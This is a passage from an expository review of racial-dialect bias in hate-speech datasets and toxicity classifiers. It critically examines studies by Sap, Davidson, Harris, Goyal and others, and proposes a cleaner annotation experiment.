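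Perspective gave a much less dramatic result. When Sap and colleagues scored tweets with it in December 2018, its toxicity scores correlated with the AAE scores at 0.31 in the Davidson collection and 0.45 in the Founta collection. Among 100,000 random tweets from Blodgett's data, the correlation was only 0.06, and the correlation with self-reported African American race was 0.04. Correlations tend to be low when few of the tweets are toxic or in AAE, so these figures don't rule out a large ratio. But the classifier and the estimator were the same each time, which suggests that how researchers selected the labelled tweets accounts for much of the higher correlation in the Davidson and Founta collections.

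### How seed words can produce a correlation

Every tweet in the 2017 Davidson collection contains at least one term from HateBase. According to the 2019 audit by Davidson and colleagues, AAE is over-represented in that collection because some HateBase terms associated with the dialect are especially frequent on Twitter. Other HateBase terms, such as "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", have harmless everyday meanings. Sap and colleagues found that these three terms were evidence against hate speech in a simple model fitted to the labels.

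An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a collection has 1,000 AAE tweets, of which 900 contain a swear word and 100 contain "yankees", and 1,000 White-aligned tweets, of which 500 contain the swear word and 500 contain "yankees". The annotators label every tweet with the swear word as offensive and the rest as harmless, whatever the dialect. Then 90% of the AAE tweets and 50% of the White-aligned ones are labelled offensive, or 70% overall, and the correlation between dialect and label is

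$$r = \frac{(0.9 - 0.5)/2}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.44$$

This correlation of 0.44 is about as high as the real 0.42, although the annotators treated both dialects alike. But if AAE speakers mostly use the swear word in a friendly way, the annotators' rule led them to mislabel hundreds of AAE tweets. The correlation would be 0.44 either way, so we can't use it to detect such errors.

This objection applies less to the Founta collection, because its creators started with a random sample of tweets and then added tweets that had negative sentiment and contained HateBase terms. The correlation in that collection was only slightly lower.

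Sap and colleagues also tested whether any single word explained the correlations. They removed all tweets containing a given word, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta data, where removing tweets with "n\*gga" or "n\*ggas" cut the correlation from 0.141 to 0.047. Removing the same tweets slightly raised the correlation with "abusive", to 0.376. So one word explains most of the link between AAE and "hateful", but no single word explains the link with "abusive" or "offensive". Because the test removed only one word at a time, it doesn't show whether a few swear words together could explain those links.

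Whether the annotators were wrong depends partly on the definition they had to apply. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2017 "offensive" category as covering any speech that includes profanity, harmful or not. By that definition, an annotator who labels "I saw his ass yesterday" offensive is right. But Davidson's 2019 audit reports that the crowd workers were told to judge the whole tweet and its likely context instead of particular words, which would make the label a mistake.

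### Five datasets and two swear words

Davidson, who led the 2019 audit, had helped to build one of the datasets it criticises. The team trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. Two were the Davidson and Founta collections. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had built the third in 2016 and labelled it themselves. For the fourth, Waseem had relabelled part of the third and added new tweets, with feminist and anti-racism activists helping to label them all. Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues had labelled the fifth by hand in 2017.

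The audit used 1.1 million tweets by users with an average AAE score of at least 80% and 14.5 million by users with equally high White-aligned scores. The team drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets each classifier assigned to each category across the samples.

| Training data | Category | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
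| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

White-aligned tweets had the higher rate only for racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, and the classifier trained on that data labeled at most 0.3% of either group's tweets as racist.

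The gap appeared with several kinds of annotators. The activists' labels produced a ratio of 2.0 for sexism, so expertise in feminism and racism did not remove the gap, though that expertise does not imply knowledge of AAE. In the Founta collection, 48% of the crowd workers were in Venezuela. Davidson and colleagues ask whether these workers understood English well enough for the task, and say that Founta's team had not considered the effect on the labels. Few of these workers can have known AAE well. But the Davidson collection, whose crowd workers were in the United States, produced even larger ratios.

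The audit then compared only tweets that contained a particular word. Among tweets containing "n\*gga", the classifier trained on the Davidson data labeled 57.8% of the AAE tweets hate speech and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the White-aligned ones. It therefore flagged over 99% of the tweets with the word in both groups. But the word appeared in 2.25% of all the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the White-aligned ones, so treating it the same way in both groups still flagged about fifteen times as large a share of AAE tweets. The other word tested, "b\*tch", appeared in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of White-aligned ones, and the classifier again flagged nearly all of them.

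These figures show roughly how much the two words could contribute to the gap. The classifier flagged 22.2% of all AAE tweets and 8.4% of White-aligned tweets, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, those tweets would account for only about 3.3 points, or a quarter of the gap, though plurals and other spellings might add to this if the counts left them out. Most of the gap must come from other words. Davidson and colleagues expected some of these to be innocuous features of AAE but did not examine which words their classifiers relied on.

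### If the dialects are not equally toxic

Both the outside comparison by Sap and colleagues and the 2019 audit measure how often classifiers flag each dialect. Calling the difference an excess of false positives requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues did, that the dialects are equally toxic on average. Davidson and colleagues say in their limitations that the dialects may differ in toxicity.

If toxicity means profanity, the word counts above contradict the assumption, because the AAE tweets contained more of both swear words. If it means contempt for other people, equal toxicity is much more plausible. Someone who doubts even that can ask how large the real difference would have to be. Write *F* for the share of tweets that a classifier flags and *t* for the share that are truly toxic. Even if the classifier catches every toxic tweet, its false positive rate is at least

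$$\text{FPR} \geq \frac{F - t}{1 - t}$$

Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. The classifier trained on their data flagged 17.8% of AAE tweets and 8.0% of White-aligned tweets as abusive. If 3% of tweets in each dialect are abusive, the false positive rate was at least 15% for AAE and between 5% and 8% for White-aligned English. The AAE rate would fall to 8% only if about 10% of AAE tweets were abusive, more than three times the top of the estimated range. The estimate itself presumably depends on fallible labels, and the bound doesn't apply if all profanity counts as abuse. Still, the calculation shows that the higher false positive rate for AAE doesn't depend on the two dialects having exactly equal rates of abuse.

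### Swear words, spelling and grammar

Harris and colleagues tried to find out which features of AAE raise toxicity scores. They trained two versions of BERT, a neural network that processes words in context, on the Davidson and Founta collections, and applied them to 50,000 tweets with AAE scores of at least 90%. In about 6,000 of these tweets, they replaced the swear words with milder synonyms.

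| Classifier | All AAE tweets flagged | Tweets with swear words flagged | Same tweets after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson data | 29% | 99% | 66% |
| Founta data | 25% | 96% | 57% |

Each percentage combines "hate speech" with "offensive" or "abusive". The replacement had a large effect, but the classifiers still flagged more than half of the tweets. Some replacements failed. In a hand check of 50 tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But one successful replacement produced "Nah you my man bruh", a friendly sentence with no profanity, and one classifier still labeled it offensive and the other abusive.

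In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment. They confirmed that replacing swear words lowers the scores, but found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement words. The drop from 99% to 66% is therefore best read as a sign that swear words matter a lot, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed AAE phrases in four categories, such as "finna" (about to), "he be", "ain't" and "don't never". The classifier trained on the Davidson data called 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive. Among tweets with a phrase from one of the three larger categories, the figure was between 27.9% and 28.7%. The fourth category had only 138 tweets. Harris and colleagues conclude that these grammatical patterns have little impact, but all the tweets in the test already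 had very high AAE scores. The result shows that "he be" makes little difference to how the classifier labels a tweet full of other AAE features. It doesn't show whether the label would change if someone rewrote the same tweet in White-aligned grammar, a comparison that Harris and colleagues recommend for future work.

A larger comparison of tools gives some evidence on features other than swearing. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, two versions of the open-source classifier Detoxify, and three programs that measure positive or negative sentiment. One of their examples compares two phrases that contain no profanity or slang and differ mainly in spelling. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24, and the standard version of Detoxify gave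 them 0.03 and 0.76.

Resende and colleagues counted how many expressions from a published dictionary of Black American speech each text contained. They estimated the effect of that count on the toxicity score while holding constant swear words, parts of speech and several other features. Tweets with more AAE expressions tended to get higher scores from Perspective and standard Detoxify. Swear words had a much stronger association with the score, with a coefficient almost four times as large for Perspective. The version of Detoxify trained to reduce bias showed no significant effect of AAE expressions in tweets, but it did show one in YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews.

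The measure of AAE is weak, however. The interviews came from one collection of African American speakers and one of White speakers in Ohio. The dictionary matched about as many expressions per sentence in the White speakers' interviews as in the African American speakers' interviews, so it must contain many ordinary words. The Twitter part of the study also used only 500 tweets.

Harris and colleagues measured how far the score of a profane tweet falls when the profanity is removed. Resende and colleagues checked whether AAE expressions still go with higher scores in texts without swear words, and report that excluding all texts with swear words made no significant difference to their results. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that swear words cause a large part of the excess and other AAE words and spellings cause some of the rest.

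### Newer audits

In 2025, Ghimire, an independent researcher, found that the gap also occurs in a classifier that wasn't trained on tweets. The classifier, toxic-bert, is publicly available and was trained on Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition. Ghimire ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 White-aligned ones from Blodgett's data. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for White-aligned English. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. Because the model was trained on neither Davidson's nor Founta's collection, the way their teams selected and labelled tweets can't explain this gap.

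Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but this assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless. Some surely aren't, so these rates are really the shares of tweets flagged. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference in average scores. Ghimire did not check whether those tweets contained swear words. The test is recent, but the tweets date from 2013, and the model's documentation recommends a successor that Ghimire did not test.

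In *Language, Identity, and Bias*, a University of Georgia thesis, Dees tested three types of model on AAE posts labelled by hand for the purpose, and also reported disproportionate false positives. A set like this avoids the crowd workers' labels, but its value depends on how well the labeller knows the dialect.

The results most relevant to moderation systems in current use are those on reclaimed slurs and identity terms in the previous section, and they cover only a small part of AAE. Harris and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field lacked a collection of texts by Black people who use AAE, reliably labeled for hate speech. With such a collection, researchers could measure the false positive rate for AAE without guessing the dialect from location or assuming that the tweets are harmless.

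## Telling annotators the dialect or race of the author

Counting flagged tweets can't show whether annotators mislabelled harmless AAE, because the choice of tweets and the classifier's own generalisations could produce the same counts. An experiment can test this by keeping the tweets the same and changing what annotators know about them. Sap and colleagues ran one for the 2019 paper in which they reported the correlations between AAE and toxic labels. They gave annotators information about a tweet's dialect or author before asking for a rating, a method they called priming.

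### Three versions of one task

The researchers chose 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta collections to cover different dialects and toxicity categories. They recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the tweets. The task had three versions, each with separate workers, and five workers rated each tweet.

The 110 workers in the control version saw only the text. The 143 workers in the dialect version also saw the tweet's likely dialect, taken from Blodgett's dialect estimator, in a line such as "which our AI system thinks is in African American English". The 81 workers in the race version saw an introduction such as "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted". The researchers didn't know the Twitter users' race and inferred it from the dialect score, so both versions gave workers the same estimate in different words. Workers could tick a box if the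 prediction seemed wrong, but Sap and colleagues don't report how often anyone did.

About three-quarters of the workers in each version described themselves as White. They all answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each tweet seemed offensive or disrespectful to them, and whether it could be offensive or disrespectful to anyone.

Two workers who rated the same tweet gave the same answer about 75% of the time on each question. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 for offence to anyone and 0.30 for offence to the workers themselves, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

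The control ratings correlated with the original labels at 0.59 in the Davidson collection and only 0.33 in the Founta collection, so the control version reproduced the original labelling only loosely.

### How the ratings changed

The table shows how workers rated the AAE tweets. The means count "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

| Offensive to whom | Version | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
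| Anyone | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Anyone | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Anyone | Race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| The worker | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| The worker | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| The worker | Race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

For offence to anyone, the means in the control and dialect versions are

$$0.425 + 0.5 \times 0.251 \approx 0.55 \qquad 0.331 + 0.5 \times 0.227 \approx 0.44$$

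Both kinds of priming lowered this mean by about a fifth, and Sap and colleagues report that both changes were statistically significant. On the more personal question, telling workers the author's likely race lowered the mean by nearly a quarter, a significant change, while telling them the dialect lowered it by only about a tenth, which was not significant.

The dialect and race versions had the same mean rating for offence to anyone, but the answers differed slightly. Workers in the dialect version gave more "no" answers, while workers in the race version gave fewer "yes" answers and more "maybe" answers. If a developer counted every "maybe" as a "yes", the share of offensive ratings would fall from 68% to 56% with dialect priming and to 59% with race priming.

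Either way, most of the perceived offensiveness remained. Some of it should have remained, because the researchers deliberately included tweets with toxic labels. But they didn't ask AAE speakers to judge the tweets, so we can't tell how far the ratings would have fallen if every worker had read every tweet correctly.

A modest change in individual ratings can produce a larger change in majority labels. Suppose the chance that a worker says "yes" to any AAE tweet equals the share in the table for offence to anyone. At least three of five workers would then say "yes" to 36% of the tweets in the control version, 21% in the dialect version and 16% in the race version. Real tweets differ a lot, so these figures are only an illustration. Sap and colleagues don't report training a classifier on the new ratings, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that priming reduces a classifier's false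 positives.

### What the researchers told the workers

Sap and colleagues told workers in the dialect version more than the name of the dialect. According to the instructions reproduced in the paper's appendix, they also told these workers that "certain words are usually less toxic when used by a minority". As examples they gave the in-group n-word and the suffix "-ass", which "are considered harmless in African American English". Workers in the race version read nearly the same sentence, except that the words "are considered harmless when spoken by Black folks".

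The treatment therefore gave workers an estimate of the dialect, but it also told them that certain words were harmless, which was the judgement the researchers then asked them to make. A worker who already understood "I saw his ass yesterday", and disliked it, could have answered "no" because the instructions had supplied that answer.

Sap and colleagues also did not explain in the instructions that "his ass" can mean "him" in AAE, though they gave workers in the dialect version links to Wikipedia pages about the dialects. A worker who took the phrase as a remark about a man's body could have kept that reading and still rated the tweet harmless.

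The race version came with solved examples too. The two with Black authors, "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" and one containing the in-group n-word, both had the answer "not toxic". Most of the examples with White authors had the answer "toxic", including "You are a MORON". So did a complaint about "dem stupid traffic lights" with a Latino author, though that label is questionable. A worker could have inferred that Black authors' tweets are harmless without learning anything about AAE. The paper shows these examples only for the race version, so it's unclear whether other workers saw similar ones.

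Workers also had a reason to go along with this, because the researchers warned in the same instructions that they might limit the future tasks of anyone whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Requesters on Mechanical Turk need some protection against careless work, but a worker who wants more tasks and has just read that certain words are harmless can guess what answers the researchers are looking for.

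The wording of the second question adds to the difficulty. Dialect priming had its clear effect on this question, even though a tweet that AAE speakers find harmless could still offend someone else. Workers probably read the question as asking whether the tweet was offensive in general, and they could more or less get the answer to that from the instructions.

### Not wanting to seem prejudiced

Sap and colleagues also suggest, citing psychological research, that workers' wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. A White worker who has just read that the author is probably Black may hesitate to call the tweet offensive, even if they think it is.

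The figures partly fit this suspicion. Saying "this offends me" reveals more about a worker than saying "this could offend someone", so the wish to seem unprejudiced should affect answers to the personal question most. Only the race version, which named the author's race directly, significantly changed those answers. But the race version also differed from the dialect version in its examples, and perhaps in other ways. Workers in the dialect version had also read that dialects are strongly associated with race, so they could easily have guessed the author's race.

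Priming could also push ratings up. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of methods for reducing bias in toxicity classifiers, warns that priming can strengthen annotators' implicit biases rather than suppress them. A worker with a low opinion of Black people might judge a tweet more harshly after learning who probably wrote it. Average ratings fell, so any such increases were too few or too small to outweigh the decreases. Because each worker saw only one version, nobody can check how many workers' ratings rose or fell.

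### Different workers, and no result for White-aligned tweets

The paper reports t tests, a standard way to judge whether two averages differ by more than chance, and mentions no adjustment for repeated ratings by the same workers. An ordinary t test on individual ratings treats each rating as independent of the others, but a worker who is easily offended will tend to give many tweets high ratings. With five ratings for each of the 1,351 tweets, the average worker in the race version rated about 83 tweets.

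A rough correction divides the number of ratings *n* by a factor that depends on the number of ratings per worker *m* and the correlation *ρ* between two ratings by the same worker:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Sap and colleagues don't give the number of AAE tweets. If half of the sample was AAE, each version would have about 3,400 ratings of AAE tweets, or about 31 per worker in the control version. If *ρ* is 0.2, which is a guess, those 3,400 ratings carry as much information as about 480 independent ones.

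On these assumptions, in the dialect version, the fall in offence to anyone is still about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the main result probably holds. In the race version, the fall in personal offence is a little under three times its standard error. This result is less certain, particularly because workers could do as many tasks as they liked, and a few may have supplied much of the data.

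The five ratings of one tweet aren't independent either. This matters less for comparing the versions, because each used the same tweets, but it makes the results less certain to hold for other AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned workers to the two versions at random. The groups had similar shares of White workers, but they might have differed in other ways, such as how easily they took offence. The ratings of White-aligned tweets would have been a useful check. If the primed workers had also rated those tweets as a fifth less offensive, the likely explanation would be that they were more lenient, or that the longer instructions had made them more cautious. The sample included tweets in other dialects, but the paper gives the priming results only for AAE.

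Without the White-aligned ratings, it's also unclear whether priming narrowed the gap between the dialects. The gap would have stayed about the same if both sets of ratings fell equally, but it would have narrowed more than the AAE figures suggest if workers became stricter with White authors, as the solved examples might have encouraged.

Finally, the researchers did not measure how familiar the workers were with AAE. They asked optional questions about gender, age, race and political leaning, but not whether a worker spoke AAE, heard it often or understood it. Race is a poor substitute for any of these. In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE tweets.

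### How later papers describe the result

Sap and colleagues were fairly careful in their summary, writing of "insensitivity" rather than unfamiliarity. They said that annotators were less likely to label AAE tweets offensive when they knew the dialect. This is correct for offence to anyone, but the summary leaves out the weaker result for personal offence and the verdict in the instructions.

Some later descriptions of the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues claim more than it found. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) write that the study found annotators "unfamiliar" with AAE more likely to label AAE texts as racist. But Sap and colleagues asked about offence, not racism, and they didn't measure familiarity, so they could not have compared familiar with unfamiliar annotators. Rahman and colleagues add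 that people who don't speak AAE are over-represented on Mechanical Turk. That makes it reasonable to guess that the workers were unfamiliar with AAE, but a reader of their sentence would take the guess for a result.

Other papers stay closer to the experiment's results. The survey that warns about implicit biases reports only that annotators chose "non-toxic" more often when primed. Sabadin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the result locates "part of the problem in annotation rather than in the text". This is fair, since the text was the same in every version and "annotation" can include the instructions.

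Mostly White crowd workers rated AAE tweets as about a fifth less offensive to others when researchers told them both the likely dialect or race of the author and that some of the words were harmless. This describes the result more accurately than "unfamiliar annotators mislabel AAE".

### Later experiments on who is speaking

The priming experiment seems to have no published replication, so its numbers still come from only 334 workers and one sample of tweets. Several later studies have varied what people know about a speaker, but none tests the same thing.

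The closest study is *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which covers three reclaimed slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. The researchers recruited 21 annotators from the communities these words target, through organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. For each of 100 posts per slur, annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if the author didn't.

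For the n-word and the f-word, annotators tended to want fewer posts reported when they imagined an in-group author. Chance and colleagues don't give the size of this change directly, but a minimum for the n-word follows from another of their results. They compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the post's score from Perspective for attacks on identity. The average distance between the two was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors. Perspective gave each post only one score, whoever the imagined author was. The two shares must therefore differ from each other by at least

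$$0.42 - 0.14 = 0.28$$

on average. Since only six people annotated the n-word posts, this means that at least one or two of them typically changed their answer when the imagined author changed. The same calculation gives minimums of only 0.01 for the f-word and 0.04 for the b-word, which are too low to be informative.

These annotators belonged to the targeted communities and had presumably known the words for years, but they didn't know who was speaking. The race version of the 2019 experiment is hard to interpret because learning the author's race can likewise change the ratings of someone who already understands the dialect. Chance and colleagues also found that an annotator who considered a post derogatory tended to treat it the same way regardless of who had written it.

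The study's annotators answered the two questions side by side, so they could easily tell that the researchers were interested in a difference. The sample was very small, the annotators often disagreed with each other, and Chance and colleagues report no significant results from their statistical models of what made people change their answers.

In an experiment reported by PsyPost (2020), a psychology news site, 324 White participants read a short story in which a Black basketball player calls a White player by one of several names. Some participants read that the two players were friends, and others that they were strangers. Participants considered both forms of the n-word less derogatory and more friendly than "cracker" or "asshole". So White readers don't always treat the word as an attack when they know who is speaking and to whom. But the speaker was Black in every version, so the experiment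 can't show how much his race mattered, and a Black man using the word for a White man is an unusual case.

The largest study, *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, compared AI models with 1,854 people on simulated social media posts. It was a conjoint experiment, which systematically varied the slurs, the author's demographics and other attributes so that researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. In a related study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with human judgements, particularly on the norms for reclaimed slurs. That would make little sense unless the people had also considered the author's identity. But simulated posts containing slurs are a poor substitute for real tweets in AAE, where spelling and grammar may also matter.

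*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), another experiment with pairs of posts, recorded how long people took to decide. They were fastest when a post with a racist or homophobic term appeared next to an innocuous one, and slowest when neither post had an offensive term or both used anti-White language. A conspicuous word apparently speeds up the decision. The experiment doesn't show whether information about the author makes the decision more accurate.

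### An experiment that would isolate knowledge

A better experiment would separate the factors that Sap and colleagues combined, starting with a short test of how well each annotator understands African American English. One question could ask whether "Sue BIN singing" means that Sue started recently or long ago. Another could ask whether "her stupid ass" in "They done arrested her stupid ass" refers to the woman or to part of her body. The test might make annotators think about dialect, so the researchers should give it several days before the ratings, or give it to half of the annotators afterwards and compare the two groups' ratings.

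The researchers would then assign annotators at random to versions that each add one kind of information.

| Version | Example of what annotators see with the tweet |
|---|---|
| Control | A note of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the date |
| Gloss | "Here 'his ass' means 'him'." |
| Author | "The author of this tweet is Black." |
| Verdict | "Speakers of this dialect consider this tweet harmless." |

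The gloss is the best test of the knowledge explanation because it tells annotators what the words mean but leaves them to decide whether the tweet is offensive. If annotators had misread the tweet, the gloss should lower their ratings most when they did badly on the comprehension test, and hardly at all when they already knew the construction. If only the verdict lowers the ratings, the annotators were probably following instructions.

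Some glosses are easier to keep neutral than others. An annotator can read that "his ass" means "him" without learning whether the researchers consider the phrase toxic. But an annotator who reads that the in-group n-word means "guy" can tell that the researchers consider the use friendly. It may be impossible to explain the meaning of a reclaimed slur without revealing how the researchers would rate it.

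Annotators need factual knowledge to understand other posts. In the study by Chance and colleagues, one annotator took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts containing the f-slur turned out to be using the British slang word for a cigarette. A neutral note explaining posts like these would be easy to write.

The experiment also needs White-aligned tweets with similar swear words, and these should have glosses of their own so that the task looks the same. The effect of the glosses on AAE is then the change for AAE tweets minus the change for White-aligned tweets:

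$$\text{effect} = (\text{AAE}_{\text{gloss}} - \text{AAE}_{\text{control}}) - (\text{White}_{\text{gloss}} - \text{White}_{\text{control}})$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that glosses lower the mean rating from 0.55 to 0.45 for AAE tweets and from 0.40 to 0.37 for White-aligned tweets. The 0.03 drop for White-aligned tweets means the glosses made annotators slightly more lenient in general, so the effect specific to AAE is −0.10 + 0.03 = −0.07. The study should also include a few tweets that are plainly abusive in either dialect. If glosses lowered the ratings of those tweets just as much, annotators would be becoming more lenient but not more accurate.

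Rahman and colleagues had annotators highlight the derogatory language in each tweet before deciding whether it was hateful. Adding this step to a priming experiment would show whether annotators stop marking "ass" once they have read the gloss, or still mark it and change only their final answer. A questionnaire about how much each annotator cares about not seeming prejudiced would help to distinguish a real change of mind from politeness.

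The number of annotators matters more than the number of ratings. With the formula above and the same guess of 0.2 for *ρ*, 5,000 ratings from 80 people are equivalent to about 380 independent ratings, while 5,000 from 500 people, at ten each, are equivalent to about 1,800. The analysis should also include a separate baseline for each annotator and each tweet, so that one harsh annotator or one very rude tweet isn't mistaken for an effect of the glosses.

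The last step would be to train a separate classifier on the ratings from each version and test them all on tweets that AAE speakers have judged harmless. The experiment would not show how many false positives a short explanation can prevent without this step.

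## Comparing raters inside and outside the community

Besides telling annotators about a dialect, researchers can hire people who already know it. If unfamiliarity causes the excess false positives, people who know a community's language and conventions should mark less of its harmless speech as toxic than outsiders do.

Raters from inside a community don't necessarily mark less text as toxic overall than outsiders do. Someone who knows the community well can also recognise insinuations that outsiders miss, and will rate those texts as more toxic. If researchers average over all the texts, they could find no difference between the two groups even when outsiders have wrongly marked hundreds of comments as toxic and missed hundreds that are.

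How researchers choose insiders also matters. They can select for group membership, such as identifying as African American; for dialect competence, the ability to understand AAE; or for expertise in judging such texts, gained through activism, training or work in the community. These often go together, but many African Americans don't speak AAE, and an anti-racist activist may rarely have heard it. For AAE, the knowledge explanation is mainly about dialect competence, but the researchers who compared raters' labels chose raters by membership or expertise.

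### Three pools of raters and the same news comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one that identified as African American, one that identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool that identified as neither. The researchers wanted a pool likely to include AAE speakers, so they recruited people who identified as "African American" rather than "Black", but they didn't select anyone for knowledge of the dialect.

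Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments, for a total of 382,500 annotations. The comments came from a defunct news-commenting platform, the same collection that Borkan's team used. A third of the sample mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic", and separately marked identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

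The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a label are the chance that a rater gives it divided by the chance that the rater doesn't. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely than the in-group pool to give the label.

| Label | Control against African American pool | Control against LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
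| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

The differences in toxicity are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool had called 10% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would put the control pool at

$$\frac{0.957 \times 0.1/0.9}{1 + 0.957 \times 0.1/0.9} \approx 9.6\%$$

Raters outside the community were therefore, if anything, slightly more lenient. They gave only the "insult" label more often than in-group raters did, and only in the comparison with African American raters.

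Even the significant difference in toxicity may be due to chance. Each pool's 127,500 ratings came from far fewer people, and the statistical model apparently had no separate baseline for each rater. Suppose a pool had 200 raters, with about 640 ratings each, and two ratings by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05. The correction used above for the priming experiment would then reduce the effective number of ratings by a factor of about 33, leaving too few to distinguish 0.957 from 1. The safest reading is that all three pools called comments toxic about equally often.

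This result counts only weakly against the knowledge explanation. Goyal and colleagues searched for comments that mention the two groups, and they acknowledge that this mixes a community's own discussions with other people's remarks about it. The comments they print are in ordinary newspaper-comment English and contain none of the AAE constructions that an outsider might misread, so the comparison is much more relevant to identity terms than to dialect.

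The hiring process could also have made the pools more alike. Candidates answered 50 screening questions about toxicity, read an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and had to score at least 75%. The contractor then took the highest scorers. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening to avoid teaching raters a "right" answer, but the screening would still have removed people who disagreed with the general definition of toxicity.

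### Where the pools disagreed

Two pools with equal average scores can still disagree about individual comments. On a scale that spans three points, the African American and control pools' average scores differed by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools' scores did for 12.5%. Goyal and colleagues then counted how many of these comments each pool rated toxic on average, meaning its mean score fell on the toxic side of "unsure".

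| Comparison | Disputed comments toxic to the in-group pool | Disputed comments toxic to the control pool |
|---|---|---|
| African American and control | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| LGBTQ and control | 5.3% | 6.6% |

In both comparisons, the outsiders found more of the disputed comments toxic, as the knowledge explanation predicts. For comments with little disagreement, the rates were the same in both pools, at 2.3% or 2.4%. But the difference of 2.7 percentage points applies to only about 3,160 disputed comments, so it amounts to roughly 85 comments, or one in 300 of the whole set. Goyal and colleagues also warn against treating these differences as statistically significant. In at least 88% of the disputes between the African American and control pools, neither pool's average was on the toxic side.

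Some of the disagreement must also be chance, because each average comes from only five people. Suppose that raters from one pool typically differ on a comment with a standard deviation of one point, which is a guess. The difference between the averages of two groups of five from that same pool would then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.63$$

and would reach a full point about 11% of the time. That is close to the real 12.4%. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect between people with no relevant difference in identity.

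Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical. They recommend in-group raters for such comments. But two-thirds of the sample mentioned one of the two groups by design, so 71% is only slightly higher than chance. The 49% may just mean that harmless comments about other subjects are easy for everyone to rate.

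The differences between raters are clearer in individual comments. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and none of the five LGBTQ raters did. Perspective scored it at 0.5. Raters split the same way over a sarcastic remark about Christians who love their neighbours, except gay people. All five control raters, but no African American rater, marked "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" as toxic.

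The last two writers are mocking prejudice. A control rater who missed the sarcasm could have taken them for bigots, which would be a failure of understanding. But a rater could also have understood the sarcasm and still considered it rude. The sentence about fear for gay relatives is harder to explain either way, because it contains no unfamiliar words or sarcasm. The control raters may have reacted to the mention of gay people together with fear, or just read carelessly.

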